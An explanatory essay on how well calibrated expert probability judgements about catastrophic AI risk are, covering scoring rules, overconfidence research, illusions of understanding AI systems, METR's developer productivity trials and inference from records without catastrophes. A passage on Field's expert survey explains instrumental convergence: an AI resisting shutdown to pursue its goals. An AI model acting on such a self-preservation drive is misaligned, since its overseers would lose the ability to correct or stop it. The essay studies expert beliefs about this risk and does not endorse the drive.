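# How well calibrated expert judgement about advanced AI risk is, and how scarce evidence and time pressure affect it

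## What calibration means and how it is measured

Governments and AI laboratories decide how to handle advanced artificial intelligence partly by using experts' probability estimates. Experts estimate catastrophic AI risk, which is the chance that AI will cause mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Because none of these outcomes has happened, there is no record of how often they occur, and experts have to base their estimates on theory, analogy and partial evidence. How much weight an estimate deserves depends on whether the expert's confidence matches what the expert knows. This match is called calibration, and psychologists and meteorologists have long studied it in other fields.

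Safety engineers face a similar difficulty with major industrial accidents. Rae and Alexander (2017) observe in *Forecasts or fortune-telling* that such accidents are too rare for past statistics to be a good guide, and that expert judgement about them is "most necessary, but also most questionable".

### Calibration, discrimination and overconfidence

*Calibration of Probabilities*, a review of the early research by Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), gives the standard definition. People are calibrated if, over the long run, the share of their statements that turns out true equals the probability they assigned to them. Of all the things they call 80% likely, 80% should happen. If only 70% happen, they are overconfident, and if 95% happen, they are underconfident. A single miss is weak evidence of poor judgement, because even a good judge may give 70% to a statement that turns out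 false. Much stronger evidence would be a judge giving 70% to each of 10,000 independent statements, of which only 25 are true.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100 in some town. A forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. She lacks discrimination (often called resolution in the literature), the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that do not.

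Overconfidence means holding a belief with more certainty than one's accuracy justifies, and it can occur with low probabilities as well as high ones. An expert who gives a 2% chance to dangers that occur about 15% of the time is overconfident that they won't occur. So we can't tell whether an expert overestimates or underestimates a danger just from knowing that the expert is overconfident.

Confidence in a forecast also differs from confidence in one's own understanding. Events may test a forecast such as "There is a 5% chance of disaster", but "I understand how this system works" is a claim about the speaker's knowledge and needs a different kind of test. A person can understand a fair die completely and still give each face only a one in six chance. People can also be very confident in a judgement with little understanding behind it. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical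 Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) describes a 1965 experiment by the psychologist Stuart Oskamp, in which psychologists grew surer of their diagnoses as they read more of a patient's life history, without a matching gain in accuracy.

### Calibration curves and ranges

To draw a calibration curve, a researcher collects many probability judgements on questions with known answers, sorts them into bands (60% to 69%, for example), and plots the proportion that came true in each band against the band's average stated probability. Perfect calibration gives a straight diagonal line. An overconfident forecaster's curve is flatter. It lies above the diagonal at the low end, where events happen more often than the forecaster predicted, and below it at the high end, where they happen less often.

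The method requires many fair questions. Lichtenstein and colleagues warn that a handful of trick questions, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia, can make anyone look overconfident.

For quantities such as a cost or a date, experts usually give a range and a probability that the true value falls inside it. Murphy and Winkler (1974), in *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting*, call such a range a credible interval, where the probability expresses the forecaster's degree of belief. Over many questions, 90% ranges should contain the true value nine times in ten, and if they contain it only six times in ten, they are too narrow. Coverage, the share of ranges that contain the true value, has the same weakness as calibration in general. Someone who always gives very wide ranges will rarely miss, so the width of the ranges matters too.

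### Scoring a forecast

A scoring rule turns a probability and an outcome into one number. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 10% forecast scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if the event happens and (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if it does not. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will score 0.81 on about one in ten of her 10% forecasts, so researchers average scores over many questions. Some authors double the scale. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) uses a version that runs from 0 to 2, on which a 10% forecast for an event that happens scores 1.62.

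Under this rule, a forecaster gets her best expected score by announcing the probability she believes. Suppose she believes the chance is p but announces q. Her expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². The slope of that expression with respect to q is 2(q − p), so the score is lowest, and therefore best, when q equals p. Statisticians call a rule with this property proper.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in the early 1970s that the average Brier score splits into three parts. For yes-or-no events, with each group holding all the forecasts that state the same probability, it comes to:

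Brier score = c(1 − c) + average of (r − g)² − average of (g − c)²

Here c is the overall frequency of the event, r is the probability stated in a group of forecasts, and g is how often the event happened in that group. The first term depends only on the events. The second measures miscalibration, and the third measures discrimination.

In the town with 30 wet days in 100, the forecaster who always says 30% scores 0.21 + 0 − 0 = 0.21. A rival says 90% on 20 days, of which 16 turn out wet, and 10% on the other 80, of which 14 turn out wet. He is overconfident at both ends, and his score is 0.21 + 0.0065 − 0.0625 = 0.154. His score is better because his forecasts distinguish wetter days from drier ones, while she gives the same forecast every day. A good average score therefore does not establish good calibration, and the two need to be reported separately.

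The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It ranges from minus infinity to 0, which is the best score. Karger and colleagues prefer it for existential risk because it distinguishes more sharply between small probabilities.

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, no event | Log, event happens | Log, no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | −2.30 | −0.105 |
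| 1% | 0.980 | 0.0001 | −4.61 | −0.010 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.000001 | −6.91 | −0.001 |

If an event happens, the Brier score is nearly the same for a forecaster who said 1% and one who said 0.1%, while the logarithmic score is clearly worse for the second. A forecaster who said zero gets a logarithmic score of minus infinity, which no later forecasts can offset.

Both rules treat overestimates and underestimates alike. Some scholars object that missing a real extinction risk is far worse than raising a false alarm, and that the scoring should reflect this. Karger and colleagues reply that asymmetric scoring would lead forecasters to skew their numbers and would damage the field's credibility. They would have policymakers weigh the two errors afterwards, using unbiased forecasts. That seems right for calibration in particular, since a number that already includes a safety margin no longer shows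 what the expert believes.

### Why small probabilities are hard to test

So far, only the "no event" columns in the table apply to catastrophes. When nothing happens, forecasts of 1% and 0.1% get almost the same Brier score (0.0001 and 0.000001). The logarithmic score is little better at distinguishing them, because its advantage appears only after a disaster occurs.

Checking very low probabilities takes many cases. Suppose an expert gives a 1% chance to each of fifty separate dangers, and none occurs. The chance of that result is about 61% if the true rate is 1%, and about 8% (0.95 to the power 50) if it is 5%. The record therefore favours her estimate but doesn't exclude the higher rate. Ruling out a true rate above 1%, at the usual 5% level of significance, would take about 300 cases in which nothing happened. To distinguish 1% from 0.1%, fifty cases without an event shift the odds towards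 the lower figure by a factor of only 1.6. A factor of 20 takes about 330 such cases, which is more than three centuries if each case is a year.

These sums assume that the cases are independent. Fifty experts who each give 1% to the same catastrophe supply one case between them.

The difference between an annual risk of 1% and one of 0.1% would matter a great deal to a government. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) work through the arithmetic for nuclear war in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. If the chance of war is f in each year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one war in T years is 1 − (1 − f)^T. A risk of 1% a year comes to 63.4% over a century, and on the same formula 0.1% a year comes to about 9.5%.

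Lichtenstein and colleagues accept, citing work by Detlof von Winterfeldt and Ward Edwards, that most decisions turn out fairly well despite errors in probability, but they describe two exceptions. The first is when the best choice changes at a threshold. If a doctor should treat for one disease above a probability of 40% and for another below it, a small error can lead to the wrong treatment. The second is when the stakes are so large that even a modest error has serious consequences. Their example is a 1974 study of nuclear reactor safety, which built its estimates from ranges for failure rates at several levels of analysis. If every range is too narrow, they argue, the errors compound instead of cancelling. Catastrophic AI risk plausibly falls under both exceptions.

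Engineering standards have the same problem. Rae and Alexander note that the failure rates these standards require of safety-critical systems are too low for anyone ever to demonstrate. An expert who signs off such a system is in practice endorsing its design and the process that produced it, even if they state the endorsement as a probability.

### What the classic studies found

Where researchers could check judgements against the true answers, they mostly found overconfidence. The starkest evidence comes from studies, reviewed by Lichtenstein and colleagues, in which people gave ranges meant to contain the true value 98% of the time. Typically, between 20% and 50% of true values fell outside those ranges, rather than the expected 2%. In one experiment, overconfidence persisted even though participants received long historical series with the questions, such as eight years of consumer prices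 for predicting the next figure. Their ranges still missed 42% of the true answers. For 11 of the 14 questions, they could have avoided every miss by using the historical minimum and maximum as their limits.

Overconfidence also depends partly on how hard the questions are, and questions about the future of AI are among the hardest. In an earlier study by Oskamp, from 1962, students and clinicians judged from personality profiles whether hospital patients were psychiatric or medical cases. The students were right 70% of the time at first, with an average confidence of 78%. On the easy profiles, both groups were underconfident, with 87% accuracy and 83% confidence.

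In 2005 the psychologist Philip Tetlock published the best-known study of experts in the field. His summary, the University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*, reports that 284 experts made 28,000 predictions about politics and economics in tournaments between 1984 and 2003. The experts were often only slightly more accurate than chance and usually less accurate than simple extrapolation. In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Tetlock says that when experts were 90% confident of something, it happened about 70% of the time. According to a review of *Superforecasting*, the 2015 sequel that Tetlock wrote with Dan Gardner, about 15% of the events that experts gave little or no chance did happen, and about 27% of those they considered sure things did not.

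Readers have often overstated how poorly experts did in this study. Tetlock and colleagues say outright that it did not show experts to be no better than dart-throwing chimps. In forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 and scored in 2022, specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting border changes. The samples were small and the forecasters had little time, so this is only a hint that expertise can help with long-range forecasts.

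Weather forecasters are the main exception. The United States Weather Bureau collected probability forecasts of rain from sites across the country between April 1967 and March 1968. Lichtenstein and colleagues present a quarter of these data, more than 16,800 forecasts for each of three periods ahead. Stated probabilities differed from observed frequencies by an average of .03 for the nearest period and .05 for the most distant. In two experiments, Murphy and his colleague Robert Winkler also asked forecasters for temperature ranges that should have missed the actual temperature 25% of the time. The ranges missed 27% and 21% of the time. Murphy and Winkler reviewed the American programmes in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977) and concluded that forecasters can give such probabilities reliably.

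Meteorologists are not always well calibrated, though. In a 1971 study by Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein, participants forecast temperatures up to five days ahead and total rainfall over five days, and about 30% of outcomes fell outside ranges that should have contained 98% of them. Murphy credited the good results at the Weather Bureau to the forecasters' years of practice with probabilities and to the use of data from their real daily work.

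### What it takes to learn calibration

Practice helps only under certain conditions. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, use "learnability" to mean that a judge has enough background data and feedback on outcomes to build and correct a model of the subject. Weather forecasters have both, because they make the same kind of forecast every day and can check within hours, with a rain gauge, whether it rained. Kahneman and Klein (2009), who come from rival schools of psychology, reached a similar view in *Conditions for intuitive expertise*. They recommend judging an expert's intuition by how predictable the environment is and whether the expert has had the opportunity to learn its regularities.

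Feedback improved calibration in a 1958 experiment by Pauline and Joe Adams. They had people judge pairs of words over five sessions and showed 14 of them their calibration curves after each session. Thirteen improved, and the group's average error fell by 48%. Six others, who saw only a tally of their own answers, got worse. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) show theoretically that people who reason consistently and learn every earlier outcome before the next judgement should expect to be calibrated. Without that feedback, they can expect it only if they regard the events as independent.

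Moore and colleagues point out that Tetlock's experts had lacked training in probability, practice, rewards for accuracy and, above all, timely and unambiguous feedback. Forecasting tournaments tried to supply these conditions for world politics. Moore and colleagues' own tournament gathered 494,552 forecasts from 2,860 people on 344 questions over three years. Overconfidence was 3%, and 1% among forecasters who had both training and a team. So people can be well calibrated about messy human affairs, at least on questions that resolve soon enough to score.

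Feedback can also fail to improve calibration. Wright and colleagues describe blackjack dealers who saw thousands of hands a week but were no better calibrated about them than laypeople, apparently because they had no reason to pay attention. Feedback can mislead too, as when a waiter expects certain customers to tip badly, serves them badly, and so gets the poor tips he predicted.

AI catastrophe lacks nearly all of this. It has never happened, so there are no past cases to check forecasts against. Feedback on a forecast for 2100 will come after most of today's experts are dead, and if humanity goes extinct, nobody will be alive to score it. Extinction would be a clear outcome, but permanent loss of human control might not be, since observers could argue for years over whether it had happened or would last. Many questions about AI would fail the clairvoyance test, which a question passes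 if someone who could see the future would be able to answer it without asking what it meant. As with the waiter, a forecast can also change the outcome. A warning about AI may lead a laboratory to change course, and if no catastrophe follows, that doesn't show whether the warning was right.

Experts can practise calibration on short-term questions about AI, such as what score a system will reach on a test by a given date, because the answers become known. It is uncertain whether the skill would carry over to longer-term questions about AI risk. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) trained people in calibration and found modest improvement on several related tasks and none on two others.

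Where the conditions for learning are missing and no outcome is available, Wright and colleagues conclude that an analyst can only make sure that an expert's probabilities are coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability. Coherent probabilities can still be poorly calibrated. In two studies by Wright and others, the more coherent forecasters were no better calibrated than the rest.

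## How well people judge their own understanding of AI systems

Nobody can yet score a forecast of AI catastrophe, but researchers can check some of the beliefs behind one. An expert who estimates the chance of losing control of AI relies on beliefs about how these systems work and what they do for their users. Researchers can compare how well people think they understand something with how they do on a test, and what people think an AI tool does for them with its measured effect. People have made large errors in both kinds of study, though not always in the same direction.

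### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported that people think they understand everyday devices better than they do, and named this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later paper on the illusion, describes their procedure. Participants learned a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then used it to rate their understanding of how 48 items such as zippers and can openers work. They then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of the items, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated themselves again, their ratings fell.

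People overestimate their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) summarises the reasons that Rozenblit and Keil proposed. Someone who can name the main parts of a device may mistake that for knowing how the parts work together. It is also hard to tell when an explanation is complete, whereas a person either knows the capital of Peru or doesn't. And few people have to explain mechanisms in daily life, so people seldom discover that they can't.

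Another possible reason is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a speaker. That person wants instructions, not an account of short-range radio. Someone who is good at getting useful answers from a chatbot could easily mistake that skill for an understanding of how the chatbot works.

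The basic effect is well established. *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) replicated it for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 participants. It is less clear why the ratings fall. The usual account is that people notice gaps in their knowledge as they try to explain the device. But *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers and colleagues, 2023) found that people who had tried to explain how a zipper works also rated their understanding of how snow forms lower than before. Struggling with one explanation may make people more modest about everything. If so, the second rating isn't necessarily more accurate than the first, and only a test with right answers can show how much someone understands.

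Specialists can also overrate their own understanding. In *The Curse of Expertise* (2016), Matthew Fisher and Keil found that expertise made people more confident in their ability to explain things, and that they were then surprised by the limits of their explanations. More educated people judged their understanding accurately on topics they merely knew well, but overrated it in the field they had studied in depth. Keil's *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (2010) also cites views that working scientists' understanding may not be much less coarse than lay people's. Science succeeds anyway, so a field can make progress even if its members overrate their own understanding. But a survey that asks those members for a probability depends on what each of them understands.

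### Explanations of AI systems

Many AI systems now come with explanations of their outputs. Chromik and colleagues tested whether such explanations create an illusion of understanding. Participants played lenders on a fictional loan platform, where an AI model predicted the chance that each borrower would default. The model was a random forest that combined the votes of 100 decision trees, and it used only seven facts about each borrower.

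The explanations used Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides a prediction among the facts that went into it. Each borrower's explanation started from the average default rate in the data, 32%, and showed how far each fact raised or lowered the prediction. For example, having three or more dependents lowered one borrower's predicted risk by seven percentage points.

In the online version of the study, 107 people rated their understanding of the model five times on a seven-point scale. Their average rating was 4.33 after seeing only the predictions and rose to 4.75 after they explored the explanations. It changed little after they wrote down how they thought the model worked (4.61) and after they took a test on predicting its outputs (4.63). When they saw their test results, the average dropped to 3.64, lower than before they had seen any explanations. They had answered an average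 of 2.66 of the eight questions correctly, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing.

Another 40 people took part, supervised by a moderator. They spent more time on each task than the online participants and did slightly better on the test (2.85 correct). Many of them lowered their ratings as soon as they had to write an explanation, whereas most of the online participants did so only after seeing their scores.

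The participants therefore felt they understood the model fairly well even though they could predict little of its behaviour. This doesn't show that the explanations were useless, because nobody took the prediction test without them. People who saw only the model's predictions might have scored even lower.

Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Competence*, tested whether explanations help people notice a defect in an AI system. They gave systems that answer questions about pictures some of those pictures in greyscale, so the systems had no colour information. The 160 participants saw every picture in full colour and did not know about the change. Half saw only the systems' answers, and half also saw explanations, some of which mentioned colours that had not been in the input. The researchers had expected the explanations to help, but they generally made the systems seem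 more competent, whether or not the systems were performing well. The experiment measured people's opinion of a system, not of their own understanding, but both matter to someone judging what an AI can safely do.

Other studies have found that explanations help. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, includes work by Wang and Yin in which people's tested understanding improved when they learned which inputs mattered most, or what would have had to be different to change the output. In another study it covers, showing people the inner workings of a model improved their tested understanding but did not significantly increase how well they felt they understood it, so either can improve without the other.

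An explanation may be easy to follow because it leaves a lot out. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), participants understood the stated content of the explanations they found easiest well, but misjudged what those explanations omitted. Professionals may do little better. Chromik and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Harmanpreet Kaur and others, in which data scientists and machine-learning engineers took the output of explanation tools at face value and missed problems in the data and the models.

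Feedback seems to improve people's self-assessment more reliably than explanations do. In *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023), 249 people answered logic questions with advice from an AI system and estimated how well they had done. A tutorial that showed people the correct answers and why their own were wrong made these estimates more accurate, but explanations of the AI's advice did not. People who overestimated their own performance relied on the AI less than they should have.

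Some of the overestimation in such studies is a statistical effect. People who score in the bottom quarter of a short test have usually been unlucky as well as unskilled, so even an unbiased guess at their own score will tend to be too high. According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, researchers still debate how much of the overestimation this effect explains.

### METR's trial of AI coding tools

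Software developers are a harder test of the idea than lay people, because they have technical training and use AI tools in their daily work. In early 2025, METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that studies AI capabilities, ran a randomised trial with developers (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*).

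The trial had 16 developers, each working on an open-source project they had contributed to for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs or adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or disallowed AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models, which were among the best available then. The developers earned $150 an hour and completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

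Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After finishing, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI.

Becker and colleagues also asked 34 experts in economics and 54 in machine learning to predict the result. The experts received details of the study design, the projects and the developers' experience with AI, and could earn money for accurate predictions. On average, the economists predicted a 39% reduction in time and the machine-learning experts 38%. Both groups were further from the result than the developers were.

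The size of the slowdown is uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% more time. The overestimate is much better established, since reductions of 20% or 24% are far outside that interval. However, the trial tests the experts' calibration on only one case, because all 88 were predicting the same result. They also gave single figures without ranges, so we can't tell whether they were overconfident.

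The developers could tell fairly well which tasks would be long and which would be short. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 would be none. But they misjudged how AI affected the time they took.

These two findings are compatible because a correlation does not change if every forecast is too low by the same proportion. For example, if two tasks would take 60 and 120 minutes without AI, a developer who expects AI to save 24% of that time will forecast about 46 and 91 minutes. If AI instead adds 19%, the tasks will take about 71 and 143 minutes. The developer has correctly predicted that the second task would take twice as long as the first, despite wrongly expecting AI to save time.

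The difference probably comes from the feedback developers get. Each time they finish a task, they learn how long it took, and after years on a project they have done this hundreds of times. But they do each task only once, with or without AI, and never see how long it would have taken the other way, so they can use AI every day for a year without getting direct evidence of how much time it saves.

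Screen recordings showed that, with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said working with AI took less effort, which might explain why the work felt faster, but Becker and colleagues found the evidence on this unclear.

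They also warn against generalising from the result. These developers knew their code extremely well, which left less for AI to add, and the tools struggled with such large projects. AI might have saved a lot of time on a new or unfamiliar project, even in early 2025.

### Later measurements and self-reports

AI tools have improved greatly since then, and the measured slowdown is no guide to current systems. In August 2025 METR began a second experiment, in which 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones completed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026), published in February, gives the results as changes in the time taken, so a negative number means developers were faster with AI. The table uses that scale for all the figures.

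| Estimate | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast, early 2025 trial | −39% | |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | |
| Measured, early 2025 trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Measured, late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Measured, late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

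Both later intervals include zero. The interval for the returning developers overlaps slightly with the one from the first trial, so the figures alone don't prove that the effect of AI changed.

METR nevertheless thinks that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, and that its figures understate the gain. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. The experiment therefore lost many of the people and tasks for which AI was probably most useful. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which may have put people off. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took. METR calls the data "only very weak evidence"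 for the size of the improvement.

Weak evidence suggests that developers can tell where AI will help. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a re-analysis by a pseudonymous author, estimated a 12% speedup on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. The difference is modest, but the sample was already missing many such tasks.

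In May 2026 METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, who answered between February and April. METR asked separately about the speed and the value of their work, because people may use AI to do many quick tasks that matter little. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported increase in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording. Looking back, respondents estimated that the increase in value was 1.3 times in March 2025, and they expected it to be 2.5 times by March 2027.

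Working three times as fast means taking 67% less time, a far larger gain than either group showed in the late 2025 experiment. The two figures come from different people, tasks and tools, and the experiment probably missed the largest gains, so the gap doesn't measure anyone's error. METR has other reasons to doubt the highest answers. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could check the public output of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

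METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They knew about the first trial, and METR leans towards thinking this made their answers more accurate, but it acknowledges that they may have overcorrected or that their work may differ from other people's. Another problem is that only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

Even specialists at the same organisation disagree about how much AI now helps. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues from this figure and standard economic assumptions that coding agents alone must have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, but some of his colleagues disagree.

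His argument assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025 and that AI does not pad code with extra lines. The first METR trial had already given reason to doubt this, because developers with AI wrote 47% more lines per hour of forecast work while taking longer to finish. But padding on that scale would explain only a small part of Anthropic's eightfold figure.

### When people underestimate the benefit

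In at least one trial, programmers underestimated how much AI had helped them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) describes an experiment in which programmers hired through the freelancing site Upwork all built the same simple web server, some of them with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Those with Copilot were 56% faster, but on average they estimated their gain at about 35%. The interval for the measured gain runs from 21% to 89%, so the true figure could be close to their estimate. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that people always overestimate how much AI helps them.

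Lobentanzer attributes the contrast with the METR trial to the tasks. The web server was a small, self-contained job, and Becker and colleagues point out that the AI had probably seen many like it in training. The programmers also lacked the advantage of years on the same project. Generalising from one setting to the other would lead to errors in a predictable direction. Forecasters who had mostly read about experiments like the Copilot trial would naturally have expected METR's trial to show a large speedup.

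Doctors made a different kind of error in another study that Lobentanzer reviews. It followed 252 physicians who used AI tools that listen to appointments and draft the notes, and 86.5% of them believed they were spending less time on documentation. Greater use of the tools was associated with a modest time saving, so the general belief had some basis. But the physicians who thought they had saved time were no more likely than the others to have done so. In forecasting terms, their judgements had no discrimination, so a hospital would have learned almost nothing by asking its doctors which of them benefited from the tools.

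### Familiarity with AI safety concepts

Experts disagree about whether advanced AI could escape human control. Some prominent researchers consider an AI catastrophe almost certain, while others put the chance near zero. Field (2025) sought to explain this disagreement in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, which surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academic researchers, about how well they knew various concepts and what they believed about risk.

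One of the concepts was instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals. A system with almost any goal is more likely to achieve it if nobody switches the system off, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off even if its designers never intended that. The idea is central to many arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous.

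Only 21% of the experts said they knew the concept well or fairly well. Field's abstract gives this as the share who "had heard of" it, but the detailed results show that more had. In those results, 63% had never heard of the concept or had heard only the name, and the other 37% said they knew at least a little about it.

People who knew the concept better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from AI are "generally overstated". The difference was larger for scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Of those familiar with it, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

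An expert who is sure that people could always switch off a dangerous system, but has never heard the argument that the system might resist, has not weighed a major objection. That is a good reason to give less weight to the expert's confidence, but it doesn't show that the conclusion is wrong, or that people who know the argument are right to accept it. Similarly, people who can explain what a rising sign is are presumably more likely than others to believe in astrology, but that correlation isn't evidence for astrology.

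Concern could also lead to familiarity. Researchers who already worry about AI have much more reason to read about AI safety than those who find the worry far-fetched. About 9% of the sample worked on AI safety, and most of these came from the fellowship programme that supported Field's research. Their jobs require them to know the vocabulary, and many presumably chose those jobs because they were concerned. On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), their average response to the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry.

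A small group like this could account for part of the overall relationship, which is weak. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% (the correlation squared) of the variation in people's answers. The response rate was only about 10%, and Field acknowledges that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

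The experts in this survey also rated their own familiarity with the concept, choosing from options that ran from "never heard of it" to "know it well". Nobody checked whether they could explain it. Given what Rozenblit, Keil and Fisher found, some who claimed to know it well would probably have struggled to explain it.

Experts can also accept the idea behind instrumental convergence without knowing what the term means. About half of the sample (51%) agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge by themselves in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what the concept predicts. Even if everyone who knew at least a little about the concept agreed, roughly one expert in seven must have agreed while knowing no more than its name.

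Like the sceptics, the most concerned participants had gaps in their knowledge. They were slightly less familiar than the others with standard machine-learning concepts. If unfamiliarity were enough to discredit a judgement, it would discredit theirs too, since a forecast about future AI depends on how the technology works as well as on arguments about what goals it might have.

Field's survey included a small experiment on whether reading the arguments changes people's minds. Each participant read one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three warned about advanced technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. This is only weak evidence against the idea that scepticism comes mainly from not knowing the arguments, because the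 passages took less than five minutes to read and only 87 participants reached the final part of the survey. A stronger test would teach the concepts at length to randomly chosen researchers, check what they had learned, and compare their views with those of researchers who had not taken the course.

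## Judging catastrophic risk from very little evidence

Even experts who understand AI systems well have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe without any past AI catastrophes to study. Their absence is some evidence that the risk is lower, because a technology that often caused catastrophes would probably have caused one by now. How much this evidence should lower an expert's estimate depends on what the expert believed beforehand.

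### What a record without catastrophes can show

The classic tool for this problem is the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used in the eighteenth century to estimate how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow. Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*, give a general form of it. An analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses beliefs about an unknown rate before seeing the data. Priors of a common type (beta distributions) work like a set of imaginary earlier years, a of them quiet and b of them with an event. After n real years without an event, the chance of one in the next year is:

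b / (n + a + b)

Laplace's uniform prior treats every annual rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which is equivalent to having already observed one quiet year and one year with an event. After ten quiet years, the estimated chance of an event in the next year is 1/12, or about 8%. Suppose an analyst instead starts out expecting one event in 100 years, and gives that expectation the weight of ten years of observations (9.9 quiet years and 0.1 years with an event). After the same ten quiet years, the analyst's estimate is 0.1/20, or 0.5%. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 17 because the priors differ.

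The uniform prior implies a 50% chance of catastrophe in the first year, even though it is meant to express ignorance. Another standard prior for expressing ignorance, named after Harold Jeffreys, gives a 4.5% chance of catastrophe in the next year after ten years without one. Martin and colleagues ask why two priors that both express ignorance should disagree about the same data. They propose a method that needs no prior, but for a record without events its answer generally falls between those given by the uniform and Jeffreys priors.

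The biologist J. B. S. Haldane gave some weight to the possibility that an event never happens. If an analyst starts by giving that possibility a 50% chance, then after n years without the event, its chance of happening in the next year is 1/(n + 2)², according to *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023). After ten years, that is 1/144.

| Starting assumption | First year | After 10 quiet years | After 100 quiet years |
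|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 50% | 8.3% | 1.0% |
| Jeffreys prior | 50% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| Even odds on "never" (Haldane) | 25% | 0.7% | 0.01% |
| Mean of 1%, weight of ten observations | 1% | 0.5% | 0.09% |

Even a century without an event leaves a hundredfold difference between the highest and lowest answers.

Another approach is to calculate only which rates the record rules out. If the yearly chance of an event is θ, the chance of n quiet years in a row is (1 − θ)^n. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) sets this equal to a small probability, usually 5%, and solves for θ, which gives an upper limit of roughly 3/n (the "rule of three"). For ten years the exact limit is 26%, so by the usual standard ten quiet years are compatible with any yearly risk from zero to one in four. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026)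 gives the example of an event with a 0.5% chance per trial, which has about a 0.7% chance of never occurring in 1,000 trials.

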